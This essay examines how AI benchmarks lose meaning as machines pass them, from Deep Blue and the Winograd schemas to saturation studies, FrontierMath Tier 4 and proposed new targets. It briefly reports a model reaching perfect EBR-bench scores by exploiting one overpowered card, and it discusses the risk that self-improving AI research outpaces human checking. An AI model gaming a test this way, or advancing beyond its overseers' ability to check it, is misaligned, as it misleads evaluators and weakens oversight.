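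That paper is better known for Newell's warning that the excellent psychology experiments he had to comment on might never add up to a theory of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as nature or nurture, and doubted that thirty more years of the same work would produce such a theory. One difficulty was that people can do the same task by very different methods. An experimenter who sees only that someone did the task does not know how, so Newell's first rule was "Know the method your subject is using".

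Newell was complaining about psychology, not AI benchmarks. He thought AI was accumulating knowledge, because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors had done and more. One of his remedies was for psychologists to work out completely how people learn and play one complex game, such as chess, so that each study would have to fit with all the others. He conceded that chess leaves out many mental activities, since "no task is universal". Another remedy was to build a single program that could do many different tasks, or take a whole standard intelligence test.

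In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that chess programs able to beat anyone would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought real intelligence depended on being able to step outside the system one is working in. In effect, he treated unbeatable chess as a criterion of general intelligence.

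Deep Blue refuted this criterion when it beat Kasparov in May 1997, since it could not discuss poetry. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted his mistake and noted how many people were rushing to explain that the machine was not really intelligent. AAAI's workshop *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) included papers called "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". Kasparov later recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that AI researchers enjoyed the attention but were dismayed that Deep Blue was so unlike the machine their predecessors had imagined.

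### Very fast fruit flies

John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, made the most specific complaint. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned something, but mainly produced "very fast fruit flies".

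McCarthy named the ideas that chess programming had lost. Early programs considered only a few promising moves, as people do. But this sometimes excluded good moves, so from about 1969 programmers relied on faster computers to examine all of the roughly 40 moves in a position. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Programmers abandoned this method too, and by 1997 programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy thought people would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, whereas the programs of the time could not have searched deeply on it.

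As chess programs improved, they used fewer of the abilities that had made chess interesting to researchers. McCarthy proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only with better ideas. His account suggests that a good proxy for intelligence can become a poor one even if nobody redefines intelligence. When computers were slow, a program needed some selection and analogy to play even moderately well. Once computers were fast enough, a program could win without those abilities, so winning became much weaker evidence of them.

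### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he intended to be hard to pass by such means. Its questions are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had used an example in the 1970s. Each is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about putting objects into containers.

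Levesque and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern also explained which questions to avoid. In their example, women stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic, depending on the version. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could tell what "they" refers to by checking which words go together.

In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% on related pronoun questions. By 2019, language models trained on similar questions scored above 90% on the Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and others then wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

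Levesque's group had warned against questions that can be answered by word association, and other researchers counted 37 of these in a standard published set of 273. A model that scores 90% gets about 246 questions right. Even if it answered all 37 by word association, it still got about 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%, so the known fault explains little of the score. The models may have picked up subtler clues, or they may have learned from text much of what people know about trophies and suitcases, which is at least part of common sense.

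Later failures don't settle the question either. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one of his favourite grade-school maths questions wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. He compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases, since people get the maths question wrong as well, and thinks such examples are getting harder to find.

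### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts by saying, whenever a machine passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence. Hofstadter's book already contained a joke about this, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Someone who reasoned that way could never accept any result as a sign of machine intelligence.

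Critics can reply that people often discover what a test requires when a machine passes it. Before 1997, no machine could beat the world champion at chess, so nobody could see what else such a machine would be able to do. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had changed their mind about chess, not about intelligence. This reply works because there was separate evidence that Deep Blue lacked general ability. If a critic's only reason for thinking that a machine lacks an ability is that it is a machine, the argument is circular.

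A reader can test the accusation by checking whether anyone gave the reason for discounting the benchmark before a machine passed it. For chess, the answer is mixed. Newell had written 25 years earlier that very different methods can perform the same task and that no task covers everything, which are good reasons not to infer general intelligence from chess. But he had also helped write the sentence linking chess to the core of human intellectual endeavour.

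In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because it reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He had distanced himself from mainstream AI for this reason almost as soon as he joined it, so he did not invent this standard after the match. But he had also predicted that a champion program would be generally intelligent. He could admit he was wrong about chess without changing his view of intelligence. Davis remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979 but wonders whether hindsight is deceiving him, which is a good reason to prefer objections printed at the time.

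The check can only show whether a critic has changed position. An objection first raised after the result may still be correct, and one way to find out is to test what it predicts. If a model passed the Winograd schemas by word association, it should fail on new ones where the associations favor the wrong answer. A critic can also cheat by publishing so many doubts in advance that one will fit any result. Enthusiasts should face the same check, since they can just as easily decide after seeing a high score that the benchmark tested general intelligence all along.

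### When the best models tie

Few benchmarks fall as publicly as chess did. Most of them saturate, and people stop quoting them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this on 60 text benchmarks with the index

e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

The index is 1 if the top five models tie exactly and about 0.02 if the gap is two standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level, including 14 that were above 0.9.

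The "nearly half" figure depends partly on a choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 93.5%, the index is 0.81. With the full 10,000 questions, the same gap is more than four standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full counts, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

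Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, although benchmark makers often hope that secrecy will protect them. Only four of the 60 were private, however, which is far too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with more questions were saturated less often. Older ones were saturated somewhat more often, but that trend was not statistically significant. The index also counts ties well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They don't regard saturation as bad in itself, because if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, a tie near the top may mean that the models have mastered that ability.

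Sometimes models tie because of how a benchmark awards points. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing results from benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests. By contest score, its ten best models fall into three reliably different groups. If each contest is instead scored pass or fail, with a pass for beating the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 and the differences among the top ten disappear, although nearly half of all runs beat that human.

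The usual response to a solved benchmark is to raise the pass mark. When Dong and colleagues required a model to beat the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on everything. A pass mark distinguishes only models whose ability is close to it. A graded score that continued above the human level distinguished among both the older and the newer models.

Pass marks hide differences on other tests too. One task in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, compares it with a threshold and discards it. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. On one of them, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, but Claude Opus 5's programs were typically 10.9 times faster than the starting point, while the other two models' programs were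 only 1.3 times faster.

Graded scoring has limits. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity, and where few runs beat the human reference, extra credit for beating it made little difference. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ten best agents score between 76% and 80%, and agents next to each other in the ranking usually differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of a typical agent's passing solutions, so the order of adjacent agents is mostly noise. In chess, finer scoring would only have shown more exactly how well Deep Blue played.

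Even a benchmark that no longer ranks the best models can be informative, because its scores still set a lower bound on what they can do. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", even if models get everything right on the day it comes out, because the score replaces a vague impression of progress with something definite. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three strongest models of their period all answered correctly and had a judge compare pairs of correct answers. In most conditions these comparisons predicted the models' capability better than the other methods it tried, though the advantage shrank when the questions were limited to those that more models could solve.

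### The fall of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 was built to last. Epoch AI published it in July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them by professors and postdoctoral researchers who had spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into a question with a checkable answer. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch AI's website once warned that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. The record lasted 14 months:

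| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | First | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | First | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Second | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Second | 97.6% |

Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If a perfect mathematician had lost the point on each of those 19 problems, they would have scored only 62% on the first version. The repairs may therefore account for a good part of the rise from 38% to 83%, but they cannot account for all of it, because at launch all the models together had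 solved only three problems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, with their solutions, so there is an obvious reason to suspect contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Memorisation would have made the first figure higher than the second, though the comparison covers an earlier model and few problems.

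A better reason for doubt existed from the start. For the three problems solved at launch, the models relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. A test that grades only the final answer cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess. This objection passes the check, since it predates the high scores and predicts that models would do badly when they had to prove things or when guessing didn't help.

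The simplest explanation of Astra's score is that the model can do hard mathematics, and most of the evidence supports this. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But Astra's ability has limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave it 68 open problems and required a computer-checked proof or disproof of each, and it solved two.

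## What researchers propose to aim at once tests are passed

The open Erdős problems are one kind of replacement for a solved benchmark, since no person has solved them. In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Burnham lists such unsolved problems among four ways forward. Reasoning benchmarks used to consist of text tasks that were easy to grade and that experts could do within several hours and better than machines. Burnham thinks this combination is obsolete and that designers now have to give up at least one of these features, which takes more time and money.

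In August, he published nine questions that he wants Epoch AI's benchmarks to help answer:

- Can AI do whole jobs?
- Is it improving in the fields where it should have large economic effects?
- Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field?
- Why are benchmark scores correlated?
- Can AI do AI research?
- Can it learn on the fly?
- How much does it gain from thinking for longer?
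- How far does reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar tasks?
- Can AI come up with new ideas?

None of the nine questions is about whether AI is generally intelligent, though the one about correlated scores comes close. Other researchers want to drop AGI as a goal.

### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, who helped build the robot Shakey in the 1960s, proposed an employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). Machines would pass it by doing the jobs that people are paid to do, and researchers could measure progress by the share of these jobs that machines do acceptably. In principle, a thousand separate programs could pass by doing one job each, but Nilsson wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, much as an employer trains a recruit.

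Nobody has run the whole test, but the Remote Labor Index covers a small part of it. For the index, the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected real projects from freelancing platforms, along with the work that the clients had accepted. Human graders judge whether a machine's version would probably have satisfied the client. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2026, Burnham said that the failures were still dramatic and that a request to draw the Superman logo, for example, had produced an unrecognisable blob. He expects grading to become harder once the work is nearly good enough.

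Burnham's favourite test of this kind is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. It includes all the complications of running a business, but it is a single case. If the café loses money, the cause may be the agent's decisions or the location, and nobody can repeat the same month with another model. Burnham expects more tests like this, perhaps as repeated case studies.

Epoch AI has also examined whether AI models can do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The answer was "not yet", and the newer models that Hong tested also fell short.

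Paid work is a good test of usefulness, but whether work is paid is a poor guide to the intelligence it requires. Raising three children at home takes a much wider range of abilities than checking tickets, yet the employment test counts only the ticket checking. Machines might also fail the test for reasons unrelated to ability. If most people insisted on a human priest or therapist, machines couldn't get those jobs however well they could do them.

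### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Each problem's contributor also writes a program that checks proposed solutions. Contamination is not a worry while a problem remains open, because there is no solution to memorise. Burnham also points out that a mathematician wants each problem solved, so nobody has to ask what a success means for some other task.

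The format leaves out most of mathematics, though, because few interesting open problems have solutions that a program can check. Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that solves none of ten problems may be weak, or the problems may stay unsolved for another century. Almost every person would score zero, so solving such problems cannot be a requirement for general intelligence.

Burnham selects problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring a new idea. In August 2026, before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, his impression was that AI's mathematical insights had so far been of a kind that people regularly have. A checking program can confirm that a solution is correct, but mathematicians have to read the solution to judge whether the idea behind it is new.

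Some designers keep tasks that people can do but remove the maximum score. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and the score can keep rising after the model beats the best human version. Others make the tasks larger. In MirrorCode, which Adamczewski developed, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The originals range from tiny utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines.

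Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before he released it. One of these tasks was to rewrite a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. He thinks the exact specification helps because a model can always check its progress, unlike a freelancer working from a vague brief.

### Learning on the job

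A worker who starts badly but improves quickly may soon be more useful than one who starts well and stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July to test how much a model improves. The model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, and can keep notes. In the current version, it plays ten times, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. Epoch AI chose a game because learning one from scratch resembles learning a new job.

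In July, the models showed almost no sign of learning. One expert player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models scored far lower however often they played. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and the day ends when the cards run out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

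According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts in September by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the organisation then banned the card because it bypassed much of the strategy the test was supposed to measure, though the organisation accepted that using it was legitimate. The ban is understandable, but people also learn through practice to notice when one card is much too strong. The human scores date from before the ban, so machines now play without a card that helped the best human tester.

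A model can score well without learning anything if it was good from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares each model's score with ten playthroughs to its score with only two. A model that scores 12 with ten and 9 with two has a learning score of 3. At the time of an outside audit that summer, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, several leading models had scores between 2 and 3, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one experimental setting.

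More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is a little uneven. Epoch AI measures people's gains against their first two playthroughs, which they knew would not count, so those gains may be somewhat inflated. The data also cover only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks.

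The auditors, Generality Labs, praised the game but doubted how well it measured learning. A model can carry lessons forward only through its notes and summaries of earlier play, and the auditors thought this set-up held models back. Epoch AI rejected most of their suggestions, including forcing models to reorganise their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability to learn. This seems fair, since an employee who writes down nothing useful will also learn slowly. But the test covers only one game, and nobody knows how closely progress at it matches progress at office work.

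### Automated AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company reports that it has already reached its earlier goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI judges its progress partly by how well AI agents do the work its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25%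 at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are real tasks, which most benchmarks only imitate, but the sample keeps changing. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may hand over more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also assign harder tasks, which would lower it. For the September report, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

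An agent that completes 46% of short tasks is still far from running a project alone. If a project requires five such tasks to succeed and their results are independent, the agent will finish it unaided about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. A full researcher would need to choose what to aim at, which is the ability that benchmarks have the most trouble testing.

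Outsiders have less evidence, because the most important AI research happens inside a few companies and is expensive to imitate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead measures how much AI helps a person. In a pilot, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that the newer model is more useful for that task, even if neither model could do research alone.

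The main objection to this target is that reaching it could be dangerous. An automated researcher would change the world in a way that a perfect GPQA score does not by itself, and AI that improves AI might advance faster than people can check it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about this at the same time as the company's September report. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

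### Open-ended innovation

After Astra mastered ARC Prize's games, the organization named two questions for its next benchmarks: how to evaluate AI that improves itself, and how to evaluate open-ended innovation. An open-ended task has no fixed end state and no complete scoring rule written in advance. Painters, scientists and inventors often work on such tasks.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that fixed objectives can prevent major discoveries, because the steps that lead to a discovery often look nothing like it. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes, for example, were not trying to build computers, and someone in 1850 who funded only work that looked like a step towards a computer would probably not have funded theirs.

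Their best evidence comes from an experiment with simulated robots in a maze, published in 2011. One program bred new robots from those that finished nearest to the exit. This can fail in a maze with dead ends, because a robot close to the exit may be stuck behind a wall. The program solved a hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Another program ignored the exit and bred from robots that ended up somewhere new, and it solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

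The result shows that aiming directly at a goal can be a bad way to reach it. It is weaker evidence that results should be judged without a goal, because Lehman and Stanley still counted a run as successful only if a robot reached the exit. A maze is also small enough that a search for new places will probably find the exit. The set of all possible machines is so large that a search for novelty alone could keep producing useless ones forever.

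Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define open-endedness exactly in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what it will produce later. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products.

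- Novelty means that, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*). Products far enough ahead become harder to predict.
- Learnability means that *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more of the history makes any later product easier to predict.

Suppose a listener who has heard a composer's first ten pieces predicts the 12th with an error of 3 and the 20th with an error of 8. The music is moving away from what she knows. Once she has heard 19 pieces, her error for the 20th falls to 4, so she is learning from the earlier pieces. The definition excludes a machine that prints random digits, because earlier digits never help her predict later ones, and one that repeats a single jingle, because it never surprises her.

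Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't require breadth. They count even the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, because its play was new to human experts, who could learn from it. Open-endedness therefore can't replace general intelligence as a concept, even if Hughes and colleagues are right that a superhuman intelligence would need it.

The definition also doesn't give ARC Prize a scoring rule. The result depends on the observer, since a novice may still be surprised when an expert is bored, and no finite test can show that novelty will continue. A system could also meet the definition by producing ever more intricate tax forms, each new but understandable to someone who had studied the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to decide what is interesting.

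A designer could add a list of what counts as valuable, but the system would then work towards the list. An invention nobody had thought to include would score nothing, even though the test is meant to detect such inventions. People also revise their standards in response to what they see. Critics who judged early Impressionist paintings by academic rules, for example, gave them low marks.

Evaluators can still test abilities that innovation probably requires. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes DiG-bench, which tests whether a model can discover useful things about an unfamiliar situation without instructions. In August, before Astra's release, only Opus 5 and Fable 5 solved any level 7 tasks, with a success rate of 20%. Individual people had solved every task. Clark expected machines to match people by the middle of 2027. But people have to design each situation, so a model mostly discovers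 what they put there.

Burnham suggests relying on institutions that already judge original work. An AI system could submit a paper to a conference that gives a best paper award, or enter a short-story contest. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad set a precedent when its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. However, people agree more easily about proofs than about stories, and a prize committee can reward only work it recognises as good at the time.

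### Giving up AGI as the target

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad goal for the field, whether or not anyone could measure it. They describe six traps. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for because a general system is supposed to do everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

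On this view, each project defines its own success. A team building a tool for reading X-rays, for example, would ask whether patients do better. This is a sensible way to run a project, but it doesn't remove the reason people talk about AGI. Companies already sell systems that handle a wide range of tasks, and someone has to evaluate that breadth, whatever it is called.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this property could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. They expect specialized systems to do best, and write that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

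They reach this proposal by rejecting existing definitions. They think a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, and several others inconsistent, including Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities, because these use the word "general" for a range of tasks that covers only what humans can do. They call the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

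The charge of inconsistency is mostly an objection to the word "general". A general hospital does not treat every illness, and people do not find its name contradictory. Hendrycks and colleagues could call their target "human-range intelligence" and keep the same tests.

The replacement also has trouble meeting the third requirement. An evaluator measuring the speed of learning has to choose which tasks the system should learn, as the charter's evaluator does. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility" but do not define the term. Speed alone also favours a system whose developers built in most of the answer, like system C in the card game example, so it is a better guide to usefulness than to intelligence.

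### Which targets still need a benchmark

| Target | Who or what judges success | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Clients, employers or graders | Usefulness |
| Unsolved problems | A checking program, then experts | Ability in one field |
| Learning on the job | Change in score with practice | Intelligence |
| Automated research | Researchers who hand over their own work | Effects |
| Open-ended innovation | Observers, often much later | Creativity |
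| Many specific goals | The people each project affects | Usefulness |
| Adaptable intelligence | Speed of learning useful tasks | Usefulness and intelligence |

Of the proposed aims, learning on the job most needs a benchmark. To measure how much practice helps, an evaluator has to know how well a system performed at the start and give it the same task repeatedly, which an ordinary workplace rarely allows. Adaptable intelligence needs a benchmark for the same reason. Collections of unsolved problems are also benchmarks, but each problem is useful only until someone solves it. Employers and research laboratories can judge AI by the work it does for them, but they need a common set of tasks to compare two models fairly.

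In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will reach the targets that a program can check before it reaches others, as it did with many of MirrorCode's early tasks. OpenAI's figures fit this less well, because agents did much worse at writing the code that serves models than at monitoring training runs, even though engineers can test that code by running it.

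Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. A hospital may take years to change its procedures for a tool that already works. Someone predicting those effects has to study the hospital as well as the model, because they could not tell when the procedures will change just from knowing that the model is generally intelligent.
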